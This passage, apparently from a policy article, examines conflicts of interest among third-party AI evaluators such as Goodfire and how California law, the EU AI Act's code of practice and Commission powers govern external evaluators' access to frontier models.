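The company has customers besides AI developers, including the Arc Institute, which trains models on DNA, and the Mayo Clinic. These customers want to learn biology from a model, or at least to know whether they can rely on it, so they have no obvious reason to prefer a flattering explanation. A start-up with many such customers can survive disappointing one of them.

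Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI, a Goodfire customer, considered buying the company for over $5 billion, about four times its February valuation, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be worth more without the sale. Goodfire may still expect another offer, so it has a reason to show OpenAI how useful its tools are. Finding that they don't work on OpenAI's models would hurt Goodfire considerably.

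Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, has invested in Goodfire, which is examining OpenAI's training runs. A small shareholding need not give Anthropic any influence or information, and nothing suggests it has. But as Bak-Coleman reads AEF-1, it would require only that the stake be disclosed, even if it were much larger. OpenAI presumably considered this before letting Goodfire in, since it has more to lose from a leak than the public does.

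Outsiders could test Goodfire's claims about readable neurons only because it had used open-weight models. They couldn't do the same with findings about a closed OpenAI model. None of this makes Goodfire's findings wrong, but its most trustworthy work may be its public research on models that anyone can download, even if its private work for OpenAI is more useful.

### What the law requires

The pledges and agreements are voluntary. If OpenAI ended its pilots, the assessors would have no right to keep their access. California's frontier AI law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to disclose to what extent they used third-party evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any.

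The European Union comes closer to requiring it. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them for large-scale, or "systemic", risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Under the safety and security chapter, companies must have independent external evaluators test a model as well as testing it themselves. The code lets a company skip outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. A company can also skip it after looking early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and failing to appoint any. In that case, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks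 are acceptable.

The code says that evaluation teams should have adequate access. Its examples include activations and gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would affect its output. Official documents rarely mention this kind of access, which interpretability researchers need. But the examples apply only "as appropriate", and the company is the first to judge what is appropriate. The code also suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests, far longer than Apollo had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

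A separate provision requires companies with models already on the market to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies must publish their criteria for choosing applicants. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as reporting weaknesses to the company first. They can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

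The code's terms are more generous to outsiders than those of OpenAI's pilots on publication, but much less generous on access, because a company can satisfy this provision with an ordinary online interface that doesn't show the model's activations. A university group could use such an interface to study how a model behaves without its safeguards, and perhaps to find another phenomenon like emergent misalignment, but not to find the cause inside the model.

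The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers much as the NTSB uses its own, by making a developer's staff help with an investigation they don't control. But it can use them only to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, so a scientist who wants to know whether a published explanation is correct has no right to the same access.

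European law already gives scientists something like that right for social media. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for internal data from very large platforms. They have to be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but the regulator decides. A similar procedure for AI models would let a university ask a public body for a month's access to a closed model's activations, and a developer that objected would have to justify its objection to that body.
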